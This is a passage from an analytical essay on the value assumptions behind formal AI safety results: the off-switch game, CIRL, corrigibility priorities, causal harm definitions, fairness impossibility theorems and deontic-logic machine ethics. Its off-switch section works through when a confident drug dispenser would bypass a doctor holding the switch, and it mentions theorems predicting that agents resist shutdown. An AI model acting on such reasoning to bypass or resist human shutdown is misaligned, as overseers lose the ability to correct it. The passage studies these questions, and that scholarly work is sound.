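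Santos-Grueiro suggests also looking for evidence inside the system, but says that linking internal features to reliable alignment is still an open problem. Reading Alice's program poses a similar problem, because one has to know what the variables mean. The dispenser's engineers have an easier task because they wrote the controller themselves, and their proof covers every sequence of requests, whether or not an inspector is present.

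## What do existing safety theorems assume about value?

Unlike the proof about the dispenser, some theorems about AI systems contain value words, such as "beneficial", "harm" and "fair". If the is-ought gap holds, such a theorem must either define its value word in factual terms or assume a value judgement. Three well-known groups of results mostly use factual definitions. People then make a value judgement when they choose what to put into the definition, or when they read the defined word in its ordinary sense.

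### The off-switch game

A machine with a goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal while it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) examines the conditions under which a robot would leave its off switch alone. In the game, the robot is considering an action that is worth U to a human. The human knows U, but the robot does not. The robot can act at once, which yields U, switch itself off, which yields 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot's payoff is always the same as the human's.

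The theorem is that if the human is rational, and so allows the action exactly when U is at least 0, waiting is never worse for the robot than its other options. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

For example, suppose a new dispenser can exceed the usual limit and is deciding whether to give a dying patient an extra 20 milligrams, while a doctor holds the off switch. The dispenser assigns a 60% probability to U = 10 and a 40% probability to U = −10.

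- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the doctor blocks the dose when it would be bad.

If the doctor makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so the dispenser waits only if e is below 0.4. If the dispenser were 95% sure that the dose was good, acting would be worth 9 and waiting 9.5 − 10e, so it would bypass any doctor who was wrong more than 5% of the time. Bypassing the human isn't always a defect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

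The theorem has these premises:

- a single number, U, represents what the action is worth to the human;
- the human allows the action exactly when U is at least 0;
- asking costs nothing;
- the robot maximises the expected value of U;
- for the stronger conclusion, the robot is unsure whether U is positive or negative.

All of these are descriptive, including the fourth, which describes how the engineers built the robot. The conclusion is also descriptive, since it only identifies the option with the highest expected payoff. To infer that the robot ought to wait, we need the evaluative premise that the human's utility is what counts. The paper comes closest to stating this premise in the line "by design, R's goal is to optimize utility for H", where R is the robot and H is the human.

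We can change whose utility counts without changing the mathematics. Suppose the nurse who wants to kill a patient holds the switch, and the action is a lethal dose. If U is the dose's value to the nurse, the theorem still applies. The dispenser proposes the dose and waits, and the nurse approves. If U is the dose's value to the patient, the nurse no longer chooses according to U, so the second premise is false and the theorem does not apply. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also suggest that the human in the game could represent the whole human race. U would then have to combine everyone's interests, and somebody would have to decide how to weigh them.

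### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

The off-switch game is a simple case of a more general model by the same researchers. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes this model as a formal definition of the problem of aligning a machine's values with a person's. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the human knows. The robot is supposed to help satisfy the human's wants, not copy them, so if it sees that someone wants coffee in the morning, it should try to get them coffee.

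Because both players share the reward, the human has a reason to teach. In one of the paper's examples, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.51, a human working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.02. A robot that assumed the human was choosing as if alone might infer a strong preference for paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, they lose 0.02, but the robot can infer that they have little preference and make 50 of each, worth 50.

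The main theorem shows that computing the best pair of strategies reduces to a problem with a single decision-maker, so the robot needs to track only the current state and its beliefs about θ. The theorem holds for any reward function, including the murderous nurse's. Stuart Russell, a co-author of both papers, describes machines designed along these lines as "provably beneficial". "Beneficial" means good for the human by the human's own standards, so the phrase raises the same questions as intent alignment.

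### Later versions of the game

Most later work on the off-switch game has changed its descriptive premises. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything the robot knows. In its example, only the assistant knows whether its code for deleting files is legacy or modern, and only the user knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system. Legacy code is worth 3 on the old system and −1 on the new one, while modern code is worth −5 on the old system and 5 on the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to approve only on the new system, for an average of 1. If the assistant runs legacy code without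 asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75. A perfectly helpful assistant would therefore sometimes act without asking, even when the user is perfectly rational.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is not fully rational, the robot will leave the off-switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's preferences. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that uncertainty may not be enough, because an AI might not value learning or might not be certain that it would learn what people actually prefer. Neither result changes whose utility counts. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) doesn't change this either, since it adds shutdown commands but still sets the robot's payoff by human preferences.

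Other theorems predict that capable agents will try to prevent or cause their own shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) objects to a premise of such theorems, that the agent doesn't care whether it has tried to manipulate the shutdown button. An agent that cared about respecting human preferences would probably care about this. The disputed premise is only about what the agent values, which is a fact about the agent.

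In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) replaces the single payoff with five, in order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for a failure to defer. Nayebi proves that the best policy for such an assistant always waits for the human when it can, and presents this kind of target as an alternative to encoding all of human morality. But saying that an assistant ought to have these priorities is a substantial moral claim, since a dispenser with these priorities would wait for a nurse's permission however much pain the patient was in.

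Nayebi also proves that accepting correction and benefiting people are logically independent. To guarantee a net benefit, defined as an expected task utility of at least 0, Nayebi adds two assumptions. The human must stop any action that they expect to be worse than a shutdown, and shutting down at once must be worth at least 0 on average. Whether the guarantee holds therefore depends on what counts as 0. Switching off a dying patient's dispenser might meet the second assumption if 0 is the level of a patient in severe pain, but it would not if 0 is the level of a patient whose pain is under control.

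### Harm compared with what?

Formal definitions of harm make this dependence on a baseline explicit. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, define harm using a causal model, a set of equations that describe how some events depend on others. They add a utility for each outcome and a default utility, d. Leaving out some technical conditions, an action harms a person if:

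1. the person's utility in the actual outcome is below d; and
2. the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

They use a definition of "caused" that handles backup causes. For example, a heart attack that kills a man still harms him even if a cannonball would have killed him a moment later.

The original dispenser stops at 40 milligrams when a dying patient needs 60. Suppose the patient's utility is 1 if the pain is under control, 0.4 with the partial relief that 40 milligrams gives, and 0 with no drug. Stopping at 40 rather than giving 60 causes a utility of 0.4 rather than 1, so the definition's second condition holds. Whether the first holds depends on d.

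| Default for a dying patient | d | Is 0.4 below d? | Did stopping at 40 mg harm the patient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain under control | 1 | yes | yes |
| The relief that 40 mg gives | 0.4 | no | no |

The doctor would choose the first default and the director the second, and they could agree on everything else in the model. Beckers and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage. They would treat a dispute over whether euthanasia harms a patient in great pain as a dispute about the default. They also note that failing to tip a waiter harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters expect tips, but not in countries where they don't.

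Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use a default action instead, and measure how much harm was done. If the actual outcome has utility U(actual), then

harm = the expected value of max(0, U(default) − U(actual)),

where U(default) is the utility that the person would have had under the default action. The expectation covers our uncertainty about what would have happened.

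They illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. 80% of patients live under either treatment. If the default is no treatment, treatment 1 harms no one, but treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1, because half of the patients it kills would have lived without it.

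The choice of default can also change whether failing to treat a patient counts as harmful. A passer-by's default is to do nothing, so doing nothing has an expected harm of 0. If clinical guidelines require a doctor to give treatment 1, that treatment is the doctor's default. Doing nothing then has an expected harm of 0.3, because survival falls from 80% to 50%.

Most machine learning systems maximise an objective that depends only on what happens, not on what would have happened otherwise. Richens and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, maximising any such objective can select a "strictly harmful" action after some change in how actions lead to outcomes. An action is strictly harmful if another action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm.

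This theorem takes the utility function and the default action as given, and its proof uses no evaluative premise. But an engineer who wants to conclude that AI systems ought to track harm must assume that harm matters in addition to the outcome. Richens and colleagues represent the extra weight given to harm with a number, λ. Someone who thinks a death is equally bad whether the doctor or the disease causes it would set λ to 0 and have no preference between the two treatments. In their model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, raising λ from 0 to 100 lowers the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day. Clinical trials can't determine λ, although they can measure the effect of each dose.

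### Which notion of harm?

Researchers still disagree about how to define harm. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) shows that comparing treatments by how many people they harm can produce a circular ranking. Its hypothetical example has three options for tuberculosis and six outcomes, numbered from 1 for death to 6 for a full cure without side effects.

| Option | Results |
|---|---|
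| No treatment | 1/6 of patients get outcome 1, 5/6 get outcome 4 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 get outcome 2, 1/2 get outcome 5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 get outcome 3, 1/6 get outcome 6 |

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. But at least two-thirds do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A hospital that switched whenever a new treatment helped at least as many people as it harmed could therefore go from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, which are worse than no treatment by the same test.

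Sawant and Stensrud prefer to call a treatment harmful if it lowers expected utility. This definition can't produce a circle. If the outcome numbers are used as utilities, all three options score 3.5. But with these utilities, the step from death to a highly drug-resistant infection is no larger than the step from a cure with side effects to one without. Sawant and Stensrud chose the numbers only for illustration, but any other choice would also involve a value judgement. Richens and colleagues' measure also avoids the circle if the default stays fixed, because each treatment then gets a single score.

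*Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) divides harm by how it comes about. A cancer drug, for example, might harm a patient directly or through its side effects. In one of the paper's examples, half of the patients lose from the direct effect and gain the same amount from the indirect effect, while the other half do the opposite. The treatment leaves nobody worse off overall, yet each path harms half of the patients. Whether "first, do no harm" forbids such a treatment depends on whether a benefit along one path can make up for harm along another.

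### Two groups and two ideas of fairness

Courts in the United States have used a score called COMPAS to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely to have been labelled high risk than white defendants who did not reoffend. The company behind the score replied that calibration was a better criterion and that COMPAS met it, as *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) recounts. A score is calibrated between groups if a given value means the same risk in every group. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) and *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) proved that if the outcome is more common in one group than another, an imperfect score can't in general be calibrated and also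 have equal error rates for both groups.

For example, suppose a hospital flags patients who are likely to become addicted to painkillers and gives them a lower limit. There are two groups of 100 patients. In group A, 50 will become addicted, and in group B, 30 will. The hospital can choose between two tests.

| | Test 1, group A | Test 1, group B | Test 2, group A | Test 2, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
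| Flagged | 75 (45 become addicted) | 25 (15) | 50 (40) | 38 (24) |
| Not flagged | 25 (5) | 75 (15) | 50 (10) | 62 (6) |
| Risk if flagged | 60% | 60% | 80% | 63% |
| Risk if not flagged | 20% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| False positive rate | 30/50 = 60% | 10/70 = 14% | 10/50 = 20% | 14/70 = 20% |
| False negative rate | 5/50 = 10% | 15/30 = 50% | 10/50 = 20% | 6/30 = 20% |

The false positive rate is the share of patients who won't become addicted that the test flags. The false negative rate is the share of patients who will become addicted that it misses. Only test 1 is calibrated, and only test 2 has equal error rates.

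A better test would not escape the conflict unless it were perfect. Let p be a group's base rate, the share who will become addicted, and let v be the risk if flagged. As a share of the group, the correct flags are p × (1 − false negative rate) and the wrong flags are (1 − p) × false positive rate. The ratio of wrong to correct flags is also (1 − v)/v. Therefore

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − false negative rate).

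Suppose some flags are correct and some are wrong. If two groups have the same v and the same error rates, then p/(1 − p) must be the same for both, so their base rates are equal.

This theorem is neutral because its only premises are arithmetic, different base rates and an imperfect test, but the choice between the tests isn't neutral. With test 1, 60% of the group A patients who would never have become addicted get less pain relief, compared with 14% in group B. With test 2, a doctor who treats all flagged patients alike treats an 80% risk the same as a 63% risk. As with the demands to control pain and never exceed M, the theorem shows that the hospital can't be obliged to meet both criteria, but it doesn't show which one to drop.

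Researchers have looked for ways to partly satisfy both calibration and equal error rates. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) considers calibrated tests with equal error costs across groups, and proves that only a perfect test can also meet a second, different equal-cost condition. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) requires the score to be calibrated and the yes-or-no decisions based on it to have equal error rates. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns a single output, but someone has to judge that each criterion matters only where it is applied. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) considers every finite checklist of criteria instead of particular combinations. It also shows that if base rates differ, removing all information about group membership, both overall and among people with the same outcome, removes everything that could help predict the outcome.

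### Neutral tools or hidden judgements?

These definitions can be read as neutral tools that take values as inputs. Beckers and colleagues leave the default to the user, as do Richens and colleagues. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017), a review that states the impossibility result in plain words, does not translate its definitions of fairness into philosophical or legal ones. On this reading, "harm" is only an abbreviation, and replacing it with "shortfall" would not affect the proofs.

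On the other reading, words such as "harm" and "fair" both describe and evaluate, so a formula that uses them can conceal a value judgement. For example, "The dispenser never harms a patient" sounds like a reason to install it, but if the same result is stated as "The dispenser never causes a shortfall from d", a reader might ask what d is.

The way researchers argue about these definitions supports the second reading. Both teams offer counterexamples to each other's definitions, which would make no sense if the definitions were only abbreviations, so both are trying to capture what "harm" ordinarily means. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who follows clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare and severe allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, Richens and colleagues' definition implies that the doctor did no harm. Richens and colleagues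 reply that no treatment is the better default in this case. Their counterexample is an officer who doesn't try to save a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter would have shot the soldier during a rescue, and another shoots him because there isn't one. Beckers and colleagues' definition implies that the officer harmed the soldier, although the soldier would have died either way.

A defender of the first reading could say that these are only facts about how people use a word, which may be true of the soldier but is less plausible where the default itself depends on an obligation. In an example from Richens and colleagues, Alice keeps her golf clubs although Bob would have liked them. They say she does not harm him, because she has no ethical obligation to give him the clubs. If she were a shop clerk and Bob had already paid, the default would be to hand them over, and keeping them would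 harm him. If the hospital chose its default this way, it would have to decide what the dispenser owes a dying patient before it could calculate whether the dispenser had harmed that patient. Arguing from "it did no harm" to "it acted as it ought" would then be circular.

The inputs do not always contain all of the values, either. Suppose Bob has a dollar, Alice steals some of it, and Eve takes pity on him and replaces what was stolen. If the default, d, is the utility of having a dollar, Bob is not below it, so on Beckers and colleagues' definition Alice did not harm him. Richens and colleagues object that one person's kindness should not cancel another's theft. The user could raise d, but it is hard to see why Bob's default should be more than he started with. The definition itself contains the judgement that nobody at or above the default has been harmed, and a user who only chose d might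 not notice it.

The first reading is therefore right about the proofs, but a definition can decide more than that reading suggests before anyone supplies the inputs. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) handles this better than most. It defines unfairness as prima facie wrongful discrimination, meaning discrimination that is wrong unless something justifies it, and invites readers who disagree to translate its claims into their own terms. The word "wrongful" makes the value judgement explicit. Being explicit matters more if such definitions become part of safety specifications, as they could under Guaranteed Safe AI, a framework for proving that AI systems meet formal requirements. A regulator who read that a dispenser provably never harms patients might not think to ask whether the default for a dying patient was 1 or 0.4.

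## How did researchers encode ethics in deontic logic for machines?

A formula that defines "harm" in a safety theorem can contain a hidden value judgement. Researchers in machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral reasoning into machines, made their value judgements more explicit by writing moral rules into formal systems, often as axioms of a deontic logic. They then used a computer to work out what follows from the rules. Since 2006 they have encoded rules for hospital robots, Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the Catholic doctrine of double effect, European data protection law and Immanuel Kant's ethics.

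### Robots that must prove an act permissible

Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, proposed that a robot should act only if it can prove, in a deontic logic that people have selected, that the act is permissible. If a drug-dispensing robot's code does not cover dying patients, the robot cannot prove that a larger dose is permitted, so it may not give one. When the code does not settle whether an act is permissible, the robot must stop and consult people, who investigate using an interactive prover.

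In Bringsjord and colleagues' design, a hospital robot reasons from three sets of formulas: an ethical code, an "ethics-free" set covering general matters such as time, events and actions, and a description of the particular hospital, including its floor plan. The evaluative premises are therefore all supposed to be in the code, which human overseers choose. Bringsjord and colleagues express no preference among ethical theories, and suggest that a hospital could combine a utilitarian rule for painkiller doses with a stricter, duty-based rule for mercy killing.

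Standard deontic logic can express that life support ought to continue, but not which robot ought to continue it. Researchers therefore used a logic of agency by the philosopher John Horty. It has one operator for "robot R ought to see to it that P" and another for "robot R sees to it that P".

Their example has two robots in an intensive care unit. Robot 1 looks after a patient who is on life support but likely to recover. It could end the life support to obtain organs for five other people. Robot 2 looks after a patient in extreme pain, and could delay an expensive painkiller to save money. The researchers consider four alternative ethical codes for governing the robots.

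| Code | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Is the best outcome provable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | must end life support | no instruction | no |
| J* | must end life support | must delay the drug | no |
| O | no instruction | must not delay the drug | no |
| O* | must not end life support | must not delay the drug | yes |

They also rank the four possible outcomes. In the best, both patients get their treatment, and in the worst, neither does. For O*, the derivation runs:

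1. Suppose that O* is in force.
2. O* includes O, so O is in force too.
3. By O*, Robot 1 ought to see to it that life support does not end.
4. By O, Robot 2 ought to see to it that the drug is not late.
5. The robots meet these obligations, so life support continues and the drug arrives on time.
6. That combination is the best outcome.

Deontic logic doesn't imply that agents do what they ought to do, so line 5 needs a separate premise. Bringsjord and colleagues assume that the robots meet all "stringent" obligations, meaning those that a robot is obliged to have. The codes impose only ordinary obligations, so the proof also has to assume that these are stringent. The first assumption goes from "ought" to "is", the reverse of the step that worried Hume. It is a descriptive claim about how the robots work, and it would be false of a faulty robot.

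Value judgements enter through both the codes and the ranking of outcomes, which the example uses to pick out O* as the right code. A hospital that ranked organs and savings above both patients could relabel the worst outcome as the best, and the same logic would then pick out J*. The overseers therefore have to choose both a ranking and a code, although the ranking nearly determines the code. Bringsjord and colleagues strongly recommend against deploying robots in life-or-death situations where the relevant experts cannot state the governing principles in clear language.

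### The same codes in an automatic prover

Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2015), in *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics*, showed that one could test the hospital codes without building a special prover. They rewrote the codes in standard deontic logic and translated the result into a description logic, one of a family of logics about things and the relations between them. Here the things are possible worlds, and a relation r links each world to the worlds that are ideal relative to it. "It is obligatory that P" becomes "P holds in every world that r links to this one". A further axiom ensures that every world has at least one ideal world, which may be itself.

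To test O*, they added the statement "in some ideal world, the best outcome does not happen" and checked whether the whole set could be true together. Their prover, Hyper, showed in 2.596 seconds that it could not, and a second program, Pellet, took 2.548 seconds. The same method can show whether a long list of norms contradicts itself, which is hard to see by reading it.

Furbach and colleagues' test shows that the best outcome happens in every ideal world, which means only that it is obligatory. They conclude that O* guarantees this outcome, but their version has no premise that the robots meet their obligations. Robot 1 could therefore end the life support even with O* in force.

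### Checking every run of the program

Whether a machine follows its ethical code depends on its program, which engineers can examine directly. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and their co-authors did this with a model checker, a tool that explores every possible run of a program, or of a simplified model of it, and looks for a run that violates a stated property. Their systems rank outcomes or principles instead of reasoning with an "ought" operator, and the theorems are about what the machine does and believes over time.

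Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, started from a small robot that Alan Winfield's team had built. Before the robot moves, its "consequence engine" simulates each available action and scores the result for everyone involved. The suggested scores are 0 for staying safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into a hole. The robot normally avoids collisions, but may collide with a person to keep them out of a hole. In trials where other robots played the people, it always saved a lone person. With two people in danger, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

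Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the engine in a simulated grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle. They proved that the robot always reaches its destination. They could not prove that nobody falls into the hole, because the hole sometimes lies between the robot and the person. They did prove that if the robot believes a person is in danger and believes it has a safe path to them, it never comes to believe that the person has fallen in.

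Three lines of the program contain the researchers' value judgements. Two give the scores, and the third gives the order of priority between types of actor, such as humans and robots. If someone reversed the order, a model checker could prove just as well that the engine gives robots priority over humans.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, gave the ranking a more general form, which they applied to uncrewed aircraft. An ethical policy is a finite list of principles, ordered by how serious it is to violate each one. They verified that their agent chooses "to the best of its beliefs, the most ethical available plan" under a given policy. The guarantee therefore depends on the agent's beliefs about the world, and the given policy supplies the evaluative premise. The order must also be total, meaning that for any two principles,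 violating one is worse than violating the other or they are equally bad. Someone who agrees with Isaiah Berlin that some values have no common measure would object to this requirement whatever the principles are.

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a similar proof for Asimov's laws, which rank not harming people above obeying them, and obeying them above the robot's own survival. They used the laws only as a test ethical code, "despite their obvious shortcomings". The model checker checked every way the laws could rank two or three available tasks and confirmed that the robot selects a task that violates the survival law only if every alternative violates a higher law. They add that this proof did not check whether the ranking matched the values of the people concerned.

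### The doctrine of double effect

Rankings of outcomes leave out intentions, which many people think matter morally. A doctor who gives a dying patient a large dose to relieve pain, knowing that it may slow their breathing, seems different from one who gives it in order to stop their breathing. The doctrine of double effect is an old attempt to explain why. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, formalised it in the deontic cognitive event calculus, which adds operators for belief, knowledge, intention and obligation to a logic of events and their effects over time. An action complies if:

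- it is not forbidden;
- its net utility is above some positive threshold, γ;
- the agent intends at least one good effect and no bad ones;
- the bad effects are not a means to the good ones.

They left out a further condition, that the agent would rather not be in the situation at all, because it needs a harder kind of reasoning.

They tested the system on two trolley problems in which a runaway trolley will kill two people unless the agent acts. In the first, the agent can switch the trolley to another track, where it will kill one person. In the second, the agent can push one person in front of it. To decide whether a death is a means of saving the two, the program deletes every formula that mentions the victim and checks whether the rescue still happens. The switch still diverts the trolley when nobody is on the other track, so that death is a side effect. Pushing fails this test because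 nothing stops the trolley once the victim is removed, so that death is a means. The program therefore approves switching and rejects pushing. This final check took about half a second for switching and a tenth of that for pushing.

The verdicts match those of most people, but they depend on values that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord set by hand. Each death has a utility of −1, and γ is 0.5. They also gave the agent an obligation to save the two people, though they say the agent would ideally derive this obligation from more basic premises. A rule in the logic then turns an obligation the agent believes it has into an intention. Like the assumption that robots meet their obligations, this rule goes from "ought" to "is", in this case to a fact about the agent's mind.

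When the doctrine is applied to the dispenser, the result can depend on the value of γ. Suppose that 60 milligrams would give a dying patient relief worth 1 but slow their breathing, which counts as −0.6. The slower breathing is neither intended nor a means to the relief. The net utility is 0.4, so the dose fails if γ is 0.5 and passes if γ is 0.3. But if the hospital's code forbids going above M, the dose fails the "not forbidden" condition whatever γ is. The doctrine can't be applied without a list of forbidden acts, so the director and the doctor could both accept it and still disagree.

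As printed, that condition seems to contain one negation too many. Read literally, it requires that the background premises do not prove the action is permitted. The accompanying prose makes clear that it should require only that they do not prove the action is forbidden. Even the corrected condition is weaker than the 2006 rule, which requires a proof that the action is permitted.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord think that the doctrine of double effect "in a sense rises above philosophical debates", because experiments have found that people's judgements follow it whatever their ethical views, and many legal systems use it. These are facts about people and courts, so we can conclude that machines ought to follow the doctrine only if we add the premise that machines ought to judge dilemmas as people do. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord come close to stating this premise when they assume that society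 will expect machines to judge in human-like ways, but that expectation could be mistaken.

The doctrine of double effect needed a moral correction because it forbids using harm as a means, and so seems to forbid sacrificing oneself to save others. People disliked this implication, so they changed the axiom to make an exception for harm that the agent knows will fall only on itself. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) describes the amended version.

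Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home that used a version of the doctrine of double effect to decide what to do if a fire broke out at night. Its designers intended it to turn on the lights so that people could see, and then evacuate them. They gave turning on the lights a utility of −1, because electricity costs money, and people's safety a utility of 10. The doctrine forbids using a bad effect as a means to a good one. Because the lights had a negative utility and helped people get out, the doctrine ruled out the plan, and the house did not evacuate anyone.

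Each line of this model looks reasonable, and Dennis and Fisher think many people would have approved it without noticing the problem. The designers could not agree on a solution at first. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a separate effect of the lights being on, so that its cost is no longer a means to anyone's escape. On this view, the designers had described the causes badly, but someone could instead conclude from the same proof that the doctrine is too strict about trivial harms.

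### Exchanging the logic as well as the morals

Each of these projects relied on a particular formalism, whereas LogiKEy, the framework that *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* presents, lets a designer replace the logic itself. It has three layers: a logic, a moral or legal theory written in that logic, and an application. A designer who dislikes a result in the application can change either the theory or the underlying logic.

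One approach is to translate each deontic logic into higher-order logic, the language of the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. For example, the translation of Åqvist's system E, a logic of conditional obligation, introduces a relation R between worlds, where "v R w" means that v is at least as good as w. It then defines "A is obligatory given B" as "A holds in every B-world that is at least as good as all the other B-worlds". Isabelle can reason about this like any other statement about worlds and relations. The definition takes about 30 lines of code, and a separate theorem shows that a formula is valid in E exactly when its translation is valid in higher-order logic.

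One test used the European Union's data protection law:

1. A company ought to process personal data lawfully.
2. If it has processed data unlawfully, it ought to erase them.
3. If it has processed data lawfully, it ought to keep them, because of a contract with the customer.
4. It has processed Peter's data unlawfully.

These statements lead to a contradiction in standard deontic logic. Statements 2 and 4 imply that the company ought to erase the data. But statements 1 and 3 imply that in every ideal world it processes the data lawfully and keeps them, so it ought not to erase them. Standard deontic logic does not allow conflicting obligations, and any statement follows from a contradiction. Isabelle therefore proved that somebody ought to kill Mary, although none of the rules mention her.

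In system E, the duty to erase data depends only on the best worlds where the processing was unlawful, and the duty to keep it depends only on the best worlds where the processing was lawful, so the two duties do not conflict. Conditional obligation handled the nurse alert after an overdose in the same way. The model finder Nitpick produced a model in which all the rules are true and nobody has a duty to kill Mary.

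Legislators and the parties to the contract supplied the evaluative premises here, and the researchers decided only how to write them down. Many hospitals would want the same arrangement, with an ethics committee in place of the legislators. For Gewirth's argument, the other main case study, a philosopher and the researchers who filled in the missing steps supplied the premises.

But choosing a logic can also settle moral questions. If a dispenser cannot exceed M, system E and Russell's logic both imply that it ought not to exceed M, while Carmo and Jones's logic implies no such obligation. A hospital that believes duties can really conflict needs a logic that allows such conflicts. LogiKEy makes these choices easy to see and to reverse. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) adopts the idea of varying the logic and uses it to check the reasoning of language models.

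### Kant's universal law as an axiom

Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, built on LogiKEy's version of Carmo and Jones's logic and added one moral axiom. Kant's Formula of Universal Law requires people to act only on principles that they could at the same time will as universal laws. If everyone who was short of cash made false promises to repay loans, lenders would stop lending, so the principle behind a false promise defeats itself. Singh's definitions are:

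- A maxim consists of circumstances C, an act A and a goal G, such as "when short of cash, falsely promise to repay a loan, to get easy money".
- A person wills a maxim if they do A whenever C holds.
- A maxim is effective for a person if the goal comes about exactly when they will it.
- A maxim is not universalisable if it is ineffective whenever everyone wills it.

The axiom prohibits a person from acting on any well-formed maxim that is not universalisable. Singh chose Kant's theory because it is comparatively easy to formalise and requires few facts about the world, and does not argue that Kant was right. Singh also had to choose an interpretation of Kant, and adopted the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's view that a bad maxim is one that would defeat its own goal if everyone adopted it.

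Singh used Nitpick to confirm that the axiom does not already follow from the underlying logic and can be added without contradiction. Singh then wrote eight tests of whether a system is faithful to Kant, including whether its obligations never contradict each other and whether it can prohibit violence. Singh's version passed all eight, an earlier formalisation by Moshe Kroy passed two, and the logic without any Kantian axiom passed none. Singh developed the system against these tests, so passing them is weaker evidence than if someone else had set them.

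Singh then applied the system to two dilemmas. The first was how to distinguish lies from jokes. Both involve saying something false, but only a lie has to be believed to work. Singh assumes that if everyone told a particular falsehood, nobody would believe it, so universal lying would defeat the liar's goal. In the second dilemma, a murderer comes to the door and asks where the intended victim is. Korsgaard argues that the murderer must be hiding their purpose, so the relevant maxim is one of lying to a liar, which could still work if everyone adopted it. Isabelle verified proofs that lying is prohibited, but that joking and lying to the murderer are permissible.

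These are good arguments in prose, but the formal proofs do not capture them because of how "well-formed" is defined. The definition should exclude empty maxims like "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast in order to eat breakfast". For a maxim with circumstances C, act A and goal G, Singh requires "if C, then A" and "if C, then G" to be false in every world. In this logic, an "if" sentence is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So a maxim is well-formed only if the circumstances hold in every world and the person never does the act or achieves the goal.

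A nurse might act on the maxim "when a patient is in pain, give a dose, so that the pain stops". If this maxim is well-formed, the patient is in pain in every world and the nurse never gives a dose. "Everyone wills this maxim" is then false in every world, so "if everyone wills it, it is ineffective" is vacuously true. The maxim therefore counts as not universalisable, and the axiom prohibits it. The same reasoning applies to every other well-formed maxim, including benevolent ones.

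The printed proofs fit this diagnosis. The proof that lying is prohibited never uses the definition of a lie or the assumption about trust. Jokes fall under the same prohibition, so the theorem that they are permissible can hold only because its assumptions contradict the axiom. The assumptions about the murderer also contradict it. Singh noticed that the common-sense assumptions in that proof go unused, but concluded that they were too weak to produce a prohibition. The eight tests could not reveal the error because three check whether the system can prohibit something and none checks whether it permits anything harmless.

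The obvious repair is to require "if C, then A" to be false in at least one world rather than in every world, and likewise for the goal. The argument against lying then works as Singh intended and needs the assumption about trust. Someone would have to check again that the axiom is consistent. Proving that jokes are permissible would also require a new premise, because the axiom only prohibits things. A natural choice, "whatever the axiom does not prohibit is permitted", is another evaluative premise.

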